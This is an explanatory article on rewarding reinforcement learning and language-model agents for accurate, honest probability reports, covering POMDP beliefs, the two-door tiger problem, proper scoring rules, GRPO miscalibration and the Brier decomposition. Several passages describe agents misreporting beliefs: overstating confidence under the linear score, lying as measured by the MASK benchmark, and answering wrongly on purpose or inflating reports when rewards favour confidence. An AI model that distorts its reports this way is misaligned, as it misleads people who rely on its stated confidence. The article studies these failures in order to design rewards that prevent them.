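# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for accurate and honest beliefs

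## Agents, hidden states, beliefs and reports

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The reward usually depends on what the agent achieves, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. A designer can also reward the agent for accurate statements about its surroundings, such as where an object is or how likely it is to be in a given place. The more accurate the statement, the higher the reward. These rewards draw on methods for scoring weather forecasts, which go back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, and on the theory of decisions in a partly hidden world, which Karl Johan Åström set out in 1965. Much of the recent work concerns agents that run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text, because these agents can state in ordinary words what they take to be true.

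At each moment the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent picks actions by a rule called its policy. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Reinforcement learning looks for such a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The algorithm responds only to the reward, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward function has no direct effect on what the agent learns.

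### Hidden states and Bayes' rule

An agent often cannot see the whole state. A robot in an office building may come to a junction that looks exactly like another one two floors up. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function, as before. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The agent never sees the true state, only an observation o. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

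To act well, the agent has to use its memory of past actions and observations. A belief summarizes that memory as a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, which add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the single most probable state would not be enough, since an agent that is lost may do best to stop and look for a landmark, and it can't tell that it is lost from the most probable state alone. Once the agent has correctly computed the full belief, no further detail of its history would add any information about the present state.

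Bayes' rule turns an old belief b into a new belief b′ after an action a and an observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction step, which moves the old probabilities to wherever the action may have taken the environment. Multiplying by O corrects the prediction by favouring the states that make the observation likely. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) warn in *Belief-State Engine* that an update without the prediction step goes wrong whenever the state can change. An earlier version of their own algorithm left this step out.

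An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of those three and tries to move east. The move works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, but if a wall is in the way, the agent stays put. The prediction step gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. The agent does not see the goal after moving, so the correction step sets the third probability to zero and scales up the rest, giving 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

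### The two-door example

The best-known POMDP, the "tiger" problem, is even smaller. As Kaelbling and colleagues describe it, a tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, uses the problem as a running example because it is simple. For studying beliefs, any object that makes a sound can replace the tiger. The object is behind the left or right door and doesn't move while the agent listens, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. One number, the probability that the object is behind the left door, gives the entire belief, as *Convex Is Back* (2025) notes for the original problem.

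Before any sound the belief is 0.5. Suppose that the agent hears a sound from the left. The new belief is

(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left, with an error independent of the first, raises it to

(0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other, not on their order or total number.

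With the original rewards, the agent can use such a belief to decide when to open a door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. After one sound, opening the door that is probably safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again is better. After two agreeing sounds, the expected reward is about +6.7. The best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed is to listen until one side has two more sounds than the other, and then to open the door on the side with fewer sounds.

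### True state, ideal belief, own belief and report

Suppose the agent has heard one sound from the left and reports a probability of 0.99 that the object is behind the left door. Judging this report requires distinguishing four things. The true state is the door the object is behind. The ideal belief is 0.85, which Bayes' rule gives when applied to everything the agent has observed, using the correct starting probabilities, transition function and observation function. The agent's own belief is the probability that the agent itself assigns. Its report is the probability it states, 0.99.

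After a single sound, the ideal belief favours the wrong door 15% of the time. The agent's own belief can also differ from the ideal one. Agents rarely start with the correct probabilities, so they have to learn them as part of a world model, which is an internal representation of what state the environment is in and how it changes. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) therefore treats the belief as an approximation that the agent computes from what it has learned. An agent that has wrongly learned that listening is 70% reliable will go to 0.70 after one sound and 0.84 after two, even though its arithmetic is correct. Approximate methods add further errors. The particle filter, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) illustrates with the tiger problem, represents a belief by a finite sample of possible states,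 so it reaches 0.85 only approximately.

Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that language-model agents, as developers commonly deploy them, carry no explicit belief from step to step and have to work one out again from a growing text log. "Left, then right" and "right, then left" both give an ideal belief of 0.5, but they are different texts and can lead to different actions. They also describe agents that commit too early, after a single informative observation. Their remedy is to compute the belief in a separate program and show the language model that belief without the log.

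*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as one that names what the agent, given its beliefs, considers most likely. An honest answer can still be false, as the paper illustrates with a football referee who must rule on offside from the reports of linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen err and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better. Another referee wrongly suspects that perfectly reliable linesmen have taken bribes, ignores them and gets the call wrong. This call is also honest, but the referee had the information needed to get it right and failed to use it because of a bad world model.

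These definitions apply to single answers. Friedl and colleagues note that a question can also ask for a probability, and that the definition of honesty must then change. The natural definition for a probability is that an honest report equals the belief. The change matters because "left" is an honest single answer whether the agent's belief in "left" is 0.51 or 0.99, and either door is an honest answer when the belief is exactly 0.5.

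In every row of the table below, the object is behind the right door but the only sound came from the left. Given that sound, the ideal belief in "left" is 0.85.

| Case | Own belief in "left" | Reported probability of "left" | Honest? | Favours the true door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | 0.85 | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Confident but mistaken, from a bad world model | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | No |
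| Confident but mistaken, from overstatement | 0.85 | 0.99 | No | No |

Someone who sees only the reports and the true state cannot tell the two confident cases apart. Confidence in the wrong door need not be a fault, because three misleading sounds in a row, which happen about once in 300 times, raise even the ideal belief in the wrong door to 0.99. The lie does better than the honest mistake on this occasion, but lying does worse over many rounds, because an agent that always contradicts the sound will favour the true door only 15% of the time.

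Calling the second row a lie also assumes something about intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Among the models tested in early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, so a high score on factual questions was not evidence of honesty.

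### Reading a belief off a system

A classical POMDP program stores its belief as a list of numbers that the designer can print, but a neural network has no such list. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, and Friedl and colleagues use the word without attributing a mind or consciousness to the system. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the word a testable meaning. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then checked whether one hidden number per case could predict the model's responses, which it did well for the most capable models.

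The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. In the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the belief they had inferred from the model's other answers. In weak models it recovered much less. The weak models' decisions also changed with the wording, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet.

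An agent can also describe the state in words. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write short claims about a text-based game, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". In the two-door example, a report might be "the object is behind the left door", labelled "probable". Scoring the labels requires turning them into numbers, which is a weak point of the method. The paper sets "probable" at about 0.75 but "unknown" at about 0, which treats having no idea as being sure that the claim is false. By its measure, the average squared error of the reports fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps of a game. The paper calls this better than chance, although always answering 0.5 would give a lower error of 0.25.

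With a language model there is a third source, the probability that the model assigns to an answer as text. A designer can compare the probability of "left" as the next word with that of "right", without asking the model how confident it is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than these probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure does better can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

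A probe is a simple statistical model that a researcher fits to a network's internal activity to recover a belief without using the network's output. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text under the influence of a hidden variable with eight possible values, trained a small network on the text, and fitted a probe to match the ideal belief about the variable. The probe's top choice was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who had the exact probabilities behind the text and 12.5% for blind guessing. But the probe still reached about 52% on a network trained on text in which the variable followed a different pattern. A working probe therefore shows that a network contains information about the hidden variable, but not that the network has learned how the variable changes.

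### Who can see the true state, and why beliefs need a reward

Jerpelea could make this comparison only because Jerpelea had created the hidden variable. The designer of any simulator has the same advantage. The designer's program places the object behind a door and stores its location, so the reward function can look it up while the agent has to listen. Singh and colleagues used the recorded state of their games in this way and had a second language model check the claims.

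After deployment, the designer usually has no record of the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the hidden variables behind ordinary text come without labels, which makes an apparent belief hard to confirm. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams all its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the laser data, and so may know less than the drone about nearby objects. Some hidden facts are confirmed later, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846 after astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Until such confirmation, feedback can depend only on what the developers observe, and Friedl and colleagues prove limits on what training with such feedback can guarantee.

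Ordinary task reward does not require an agent to compute or state its beliefs. In the tiger problem, the agent is rewarded for opening the right door and penalized for listening. The best policy needs only a running count of which side is ahead, so an agent can earn the highest possible expected reward without computing a probability. If someone then asks it for a probability, its training has not made a good answer more likely than a bad one.

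One reason to reward beliefs separately is that they may improve the agent's actions. In Singh and colleagues' agent, one part chose actions and another wrote claims. They rewarded the first part only for success in the game, and gave the second further rewards for the quality of its claims. When they removed those further rewards, average success fell from 79.3% to 60.8% with one language model, but only from 72.8% to 71.3% with another. The other reason is that people want the reports themselves, especially when the agent has information they lack. In either case, the reward can depend on the report and, where the designer can see it, on the true state, but not directly on the belief. The reward formula therefore has to make reporting its actual belief the agent's best choice, which is the purpose of a proper scoring rule.

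## Scoring rules that reward a truthful report

The simplest reward for a report is the probability that the agent reported for the true state, which statisticians call the linear score. In the two-door example, an agent that reports 0.8 for "left" receives 0.8 if the object is behind the left door and 0.2 if it is behind the right one. With this reward, an agent can gain by overstating its confidence. If its belief in "left" is 0.7, it expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 from reporting 1.

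A report of r has an expected linear score of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises until r reaches 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below 0.5, so the report shows which door the agent favours but not how sure it is. In their influential review, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show that the linear score also fails for measured quantities. Suppose a forecaster's belief about a quantity is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reporting that curve scores 0.28 on average. Reporting that the quantity is certain to lie within half a unit of 0, and equally likely to be anywhere in that range, scores 0.38 on average, although the forecaster gives this range a probability of only 38%.

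### Rules that make honesty the best report

Weather forecasters worked on this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on how to score them. The Brier score for a single event is minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If an agent believes the event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21. Reporting 1 gives −0.30, so overstating the belief no longer improves the expected score.

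The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. An agent that believes a claim is true with probability 0.7 expects a score of −0.61 if it reports 0.7 and −1.39 if it reports 0.99. Higher scores are better here, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature reverses the sign, so that lower scores are better.

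The table below gives expected scores for an agent that believes "left" has probability 0.7. The spherical score is the probability reported for the true state divided by the square root of the sum of the squared reported probabilities. The best-guess score is 1 if the true state has the highest reported probability and 0 otherwise, with the point split equally among tied states.

| Rule | Report 0.5 | Report 0.7 (honest) | Report 0.99 | Report 1 |
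|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Brier | −0.250 | −0.210 | −0.294 | −0.300 |
| Log | −0.693 | −0.611 | −1.389 | −∞ |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| Best guess | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the agent's belief, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The Brier, log and spherical scores are strictly proper. The best-guess score is proper but not strictly so, and the linear score is improper.

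The table covers only one belief, but a short proof covers all of them for the Brier score. Let p be the agent's belief that the event happens and r its report. The expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report appears only in the term −(r − p)², which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. The other term, −p(1 − p), is the loss that even an honest agent expects because it is uncertain. With more than two states, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all states, and the same argument applies to each. For two states, this sum is twice the single-event score, which does not change the best report.

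Under the log score, an agent that believes an event has probability p and reports r has an expected score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this expression with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the agent reports p.

### The function G

The expected score of an honest report depends only on the belief p, so it is a function G(p). For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the negative of the belief's entropy. For the spherical score, G(p) is the square root of p² + (1 − p)². All three curves are lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. They are also convex, which means a line segment joining two points on the curve never passes below it.

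Every proper rule has a convex G, and every convex G gives a proper rule, apart from technical conditions about infinite scores. Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) for a finite number of states, and extend it to more general forecasts. The result has a simple geometric explanation. A report r earns S(r, 1) if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it does not, so its expected score, p S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0), is a straight line in p. An agent with belief p does best to choose the report whose line is highest at p. Under a proper rule that report is r = p, so the line for r touches G at p = r and never rises above it. G therefore follows the highest line at every p, which makes it convex.

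A designer can also work in the other direction, by drawing a convex curve and reading the rewards off its tangents. If G′ is the slope of the curve, then

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

For G(p) = −p(1 − p), the slope is 2p − 1, and the formulas give a score of −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't, which is the Brier score.

The linear score shows why the lines have to be tangents. An honest report earns p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is also a convex curve. But the line for a report of 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4p, which crosses this curve instead of being tangent to it. At a belief of 0.6, the line is at 0.54 and the curve is at 0.52, so an agent with that belief earns more on average by reporting 0.7 than by reporting 0.6.

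The vertical gap between the curve and a line is the score the agent expects to lose by misreporting. For the Brier score, this gap is (r − p)², so overstating by 0.1 is penalized as much as understating by 0.1. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Other proper rules penalize errors in one direction more than the other. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a range of such rules and trained language models on them. The models tended to err in the direction that the rule penalized less.

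The shape of G also determines how much an agent gains from gathering evidence. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a V-shaped rule that other researchers designed to get an agent to make an effort before it reports. Its G consists of two straight pieces that meet at the agent's starting belief. When that belief is 0.5, as in the two-door example, the rule gives a score of 1 for favouring the correct door, 0 for favouring the wrong one and 0.5 for reporting 0.5. Listening to one sound raises the honest agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.85. Under the Brier score, with 1 added so that it also runs from 0 to 1, the same sound raises the expected score only from 0.75 to about 0.87. The V-shaped rule therefore gives the agent a stronger motive to listen, but it makes the report less informative, because all reports above 0.5 lie on the same straight piece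 of G and the agent has no reason to report 0.85 instead of 0.99.

### Choosing among proper rules

Rewarding only the best guess leads the agent to report the state it considers most likely. That works if the designer needs only that state, but in the tiger problem, for instance, the best guess alone is not enough to decide whether to listen again or open a door.

One important difference among strictly proper rules is whether the penalty has a limit. The single-event Brier score never falls below −1. The log score has no lower limit. A report of 0.99 for the wrong door scores −4.6, a report of 0.999999 scores −13.8, and a report of 1 scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The difference matters most for rare events, because the Brier score gives an agent almost no reason to get small probabilities right. Suppose an agent believes an event has a probability of 1 in 100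 but reports 1 in 1,000. It expects to lose only 0.00008 under the Brier score, compared with 0.014 under the log score. An agent that reports 0.8 when it believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.01 and 0.028 respectively.

Infinite penalties are impractical in training, so designers limit them. One way is to allow only reports from 0.01 to 0.99, and an agent with a belief in that range still does best to report it. Another is to allow every report and raise any score below −4.6 to −4.6, but the rule is then no longer proper. An agent with a belief of 0.98 would expect a better score from reporting 1 (−0.092) than from reporting 0.98 (−0.098).

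The rules also differ in how they treat probability given to false states. Suppose an object is behind the first of three doors. One agent reports probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the doors, and another reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have a log score of ln 0.6, but their Brier scores, the negated sums of squared errors over all three doors, are −0.32 and −0.24. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that, with more than two outcomes, only the log score depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery report a dispute about whether this is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists have wanted to credit near misses.

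The log and Brier scores give no credit for placing probability near the true value. Suppose a robot in a corridor is at the second square. Under either rule, a report split equally between the second and third squares scores the same as one split equally between the second and fourth. A ranked score distinguishes them by adding up the Brier scores for each question of the form "is the robot at this square or an earlier one?" The first report then scores −0.25 and the second −0.50. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the version for continuous quantities, which is also proper.

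### What the guarantee assumes

A strictly proper scoring rule makes truthful reporting the agent's best choice only if the designer sees the outcome, the agent cannot affect the outcome, the agent wants to maximize its expected score, and the report affects nothing else the agent cares about.

The designer doesn't need to know the correct probability. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the score requires only the report and the eventual outcome. But the recorded outcome has to be right. If a faulty sensor names the wrong door 10% of the time, an agent that believes "left" with probability 0.7 does best to report 0.66, the probability that the sensor will record "left" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Reports in words raise a similar difficulty, because someone has to judge whether they match the truth. Lu and colleagues warn that scores from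 a language-model judge don't guarantee truthfulness, and cite work in which invented comments could earn a higher expected score. Their method breaks a text into claims and applies a proper scoring rule to each, which guarantees truthfulness if the language model reads the claims correctly.

Many ordinary cases violate the requirement that the agent cannot affect the outcome. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a financial analyst whose published report moves the price of the stock it describes. An agent that can influence the outcome may also raise its score by making the world more predictable.

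An agent that dislikes risk will not simply maximize its expected score. For example, if the payment is 1 plus the Brier score and the agent values each payment at its square root, each additional unit of money is worth less to it. An agent with a belief of 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Economists avoid this by using the score to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, which only requires that the agent prefer winning to not winning.

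The agent must also have no other reason to distort its report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that agents inflate their reports once something other than the scoring rule rewards confidence. Tan and colleagues show that adding a score for stated confidence to a reward for correct answers can even give the agent an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, argues that one report cannot identify a belief without assumptions about the agent's preferences. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. Suppose she thinks he has a 0.7 chance of recovery, but money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. Under the Brier score her best report is about 0.82, because the extra value of money doubles the odds from 7:3 to 14:3.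 A woman who believed the chance was 0.82 and valued money equally in both outcomes would make the same report. No amount of data on her choices among bets would separate the two cases, because a change in the assumed belief can always cancel a change in the assumed value of money.

Tsakas's remedy is to ask about something in which the woman has no separate stake. Suppose her husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which he received, so a scoring rule can elicit her beliefs about that. She reports a 0.80 chance that he received the drug if he recovers, and 0.40 if he does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks recovery is, these figures must average to the known 50%, so she must give recovery a probability of 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25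 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 0.10, her belief that he would recover without the drug. The method still depends on assumptions, but they are easier to defend than assuming she does not care whether he recovers.

In a reinforcement learning agent, the same distortion arises if the reward function multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the state. A bonus that depends on the state but not on the report is harmless, because it adds the same amount to the expected score of every report. The designer can check the reward function for state-dependent multipliers. But to infer a belief from the report, the designer must also assume that the agent is trying to maximize that reward, which is an assumption about the agent's preferences.

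### Planning for a score and training on a score

A proper scoring rule can provide an incentive in two senses. In the first, an agent knows the rule, uses its own belief to calculate the expected score of each possible report, and chooses the report with the highest expected score. The proofs describe this kind of agent, and a strictly proper rule leads it to report its belief even when the belief is wrong. In the second, a training process scores the agent's reports on actual outcomes and makes the reports that scored well more likely, so the agent need not plan or know the rule.

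The same algebra applies to training, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs. Suppose the object is behind the left door in a fraction f of the rounds in which the agent hears one sound from the left. If the agent always reports r in these rounds, its average Brier score is −(r − f)² − f(1 − f), which is highest at r = f. Other strictly proper rules also peak at f. Similarly, Gneiting and Raftery state that the statistical model parameters with the highest average score approach the true ones, given enough data.

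An honest report can be inaccurate when the agent has a bad world model. Suppose the agent has wrongly learned that listening is 70% reliable. If it plans with this model, it honestly reports 0.70 after one sound. Training on outcomes pushes the report towards 0.85, which is how often the object is actually where the sound indicates. If training changes the report but not the belief behind it, the report becomes more accurate but less honest.

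Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, ran this kind of training on a lookup table, which has no beliefs in any ordinary sense. For each of 20 categories of question, the table stored the probability of giving each of 99 possible reports, from 0.01 to 0.99. Each category had its own fixed rate of "yes" answers, which was hidden from the table. The researchers drew 10,000 questions with random answers at these rates and rewarded each report with its log score. With a standard training method, the reports ended up very close to the true rates, with a calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 0.002.

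By contrast, the same reward produced poorly calibrated reports with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models. The reports went to 0.01 in categories with a rate below one half and to 0.99 in the others, and the calibration error was 0.239. The best guesses were still 75% accurate, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods.

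They traced the fault to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO draws several reports on the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that the true rate is 0.7 and the reports cluster closely around it. Under the log score, raising a report slightly gains a little when the answer is "yes" and loses more when it is "no". These effects cancel on average because "yes" is more common. But rewards within the group also vary more when the answer is "no", so the division makes the gain and the loss almost equal in size. Since "yes" is more common, the reports then drift towards certainty, as they would under the linear score. Removing the division brought the calibration error back to 0.002. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem in meteorology, where rescaling a forecaster's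 average score against that of a reference forecast generally makes a proper rule improper.

A reward for correct answers can also amount to the linear score. Suppose a network gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and samples its answer from its probabilities. If it receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability it gave to the true door. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, notes that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects this reward to produce overconfidence.

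Both papers discuss correcting the reward by subtracting the probability that the network gave to the answer it drew. Suppose the object is on the left 70% of the time and the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9. Then "left" earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and "right" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training moves probability from "left" to "right" until both averages are zero, which happens when the probability of "left" is 0.7. *SanSi* shows that the average training step is proportional to the gradient of the Brier score. In three training runs with this reward, the calibration error was between 0.064 and 0.093, slightly lower each time than with direct training on the correct answers. *Narrow Decision Models* favors applying a scoring rule directly when the true state is known, because this has the same optimum without the noise from drawing answers at random.

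The corrected reward would not make a planner honest. The training algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number and changes only the probability of each answer. A planner that chose the probabilities itself would also account for their effect on the amount subtracted from its reward. With a belief of 0.7 in "left", it would get an expected reward of 0 by answering "left" with probability 0.7, and 0.02 by answering "left" with probability 0.6. The planner would therefore understate its belief under the same reward that trains a network to report 0.7.

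## What a high belief score shows about a world model

Designers can use scores to measure agents as well as to reward them. An agent's average score over many rounds depends on its world model, but also on how hard the questions were, which scoring rule the designer chose and how much evidence the agent gathered. A better average therefore does not necessarily mean a better world model. The Brier loss is convenient for measurement. It is the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

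### Miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier loss into three parts. To see how this works, group together all the rounds in which the agent gave the same report r, and let f be the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. The average loss within the group is (r − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term can be split again once the groups are combined. If m is the fraction of all rounds in which the event happened, the average of f(1 − f) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of f. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives this step from the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. Altogether,

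average Brier loss = average of (r − f)² − average of (f − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first part is miscalibration, the second is resolution and the third is uncertainty. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains them as differences between losses. Uncertainty is the loss of a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency m. Resolution is how much lower than this the agent's loss would be if it instead reported the matching frequency f each time. Miscalibration is how much that change would reduce the agent's own loss.

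The table applies the formula to five agents in the two-door example, where the event is that the object is behind the left door. The object is there in half of all rounds, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every agent.

| Agent | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier loss | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | −0.693 |
| Reports 0.85 for the side of the sound | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1275 | −0.423 |
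| Reports 0.99 for the side of the sound | 0.0196 | 0.1225 | 0.1471 | −0.699 |
| Reports 0.15 for the side of the sound | 0.4900 | 0.1225 | 0.6175 | −1.637 |
| Hears two sounds and reports the ideal belief | 0 | 0.1644 | 0.0856 | −0.278 |

The agent that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the sound, so good calibration alone isn't evidence of a world model. The agent that reports 0.15 has the worst loss but as much resolution as the agent that reports 0.85. Its reports contain the same information, and anyone who knew they were reversed could correct them by subtracting each from 1.

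Good calibration can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose that listening is 95% reliable in half of the rooms and 75% reliable in the others. An agent that doesn't notice the difference and always reports 0.85 for the side of the sound is perfectly calibrated, even though its report is wrong in every room. The error shows up only in the agent's resolution, which is 0.1225 instead of the 0.1325 it could reach by telling the rooms apart.

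Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score has the same three parts, and that better information never lowers resolution. Here, one forecaster is at least as well informed as another if someone could turn the first one's reports, with some added randomness, into a statistical copy of the other's. In the two-door example, someone could turn the reports of the agent that hears two sounds into those of the agent that hears one by replacing 0.97 with 0.85 and 0.03 with 0.15, and tossing a coin between 0.85 and 0.15 whenever the report was 0.5.

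Estimating these quantities takes many rounds. Over ten rounds, there is about a one in five chance that no sound misleads the agents, in which case the agent that reports 0.99 beats the one that reports 0.85. Also, if an agent never gives the same report twice, each group contains one round and f is always 0 or 1, so the formula counts the whole loss as miscalibration. Forecasters therefore group similar reports together, but Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the original loss.

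### Why proper rules can disagree

The agent that reports 0.99 does far better than the agent that always reports 0.5 under the Brier score, but slightly worse under the log score, at −0.699 against −0.693. The two rules can rank these agents differently because a strictly proper rule guarantees only that the ideal report scores best, and neither agent gives the ideal report. Under the log score, the overconfident agent gains 0.270 from listening to the sound but loses 0.277 through overconfidence. Under the Brier score, it gains 0.1225 and loses 0.0196.

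The difference comes from how much weight each rule gives to different decisions. Some people act as if the event will happen whenever the reported probability is above a threshold c, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses Schervish's 1989 theorem that, under mild conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of the losses from such decisions at all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. A report of 0.99 instead of 0.85 misleads people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers, where the log score's weights are large.

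The rewards in the tiger problem give a threshold in that range. Someone who must either open a door now or walk away with nothing should open it only if the probability that it is safe is above 100/110, or about 0.91. Someone relying on the overconfident agent would open a door after one sound and lose 6.5 on average, while someone told 0.5 would walk away and lose nothing. If a right guess gained as much as a wrong guess lost, the threshold would be 0.5. The agent that always reports 0.5 would then be useless, and the overconfident agent would be as useful as the ideal one.

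So neither ranking is correct for every purpose, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the choice of rule as a value judgment. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score when overconfidence is less dangerous. Designers can also set the weights themselves, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does for agents that state their probability of completing a task. One of its rules puts extra weight on misplaced confidence in success, because such confidence can delay handing the task to a human.

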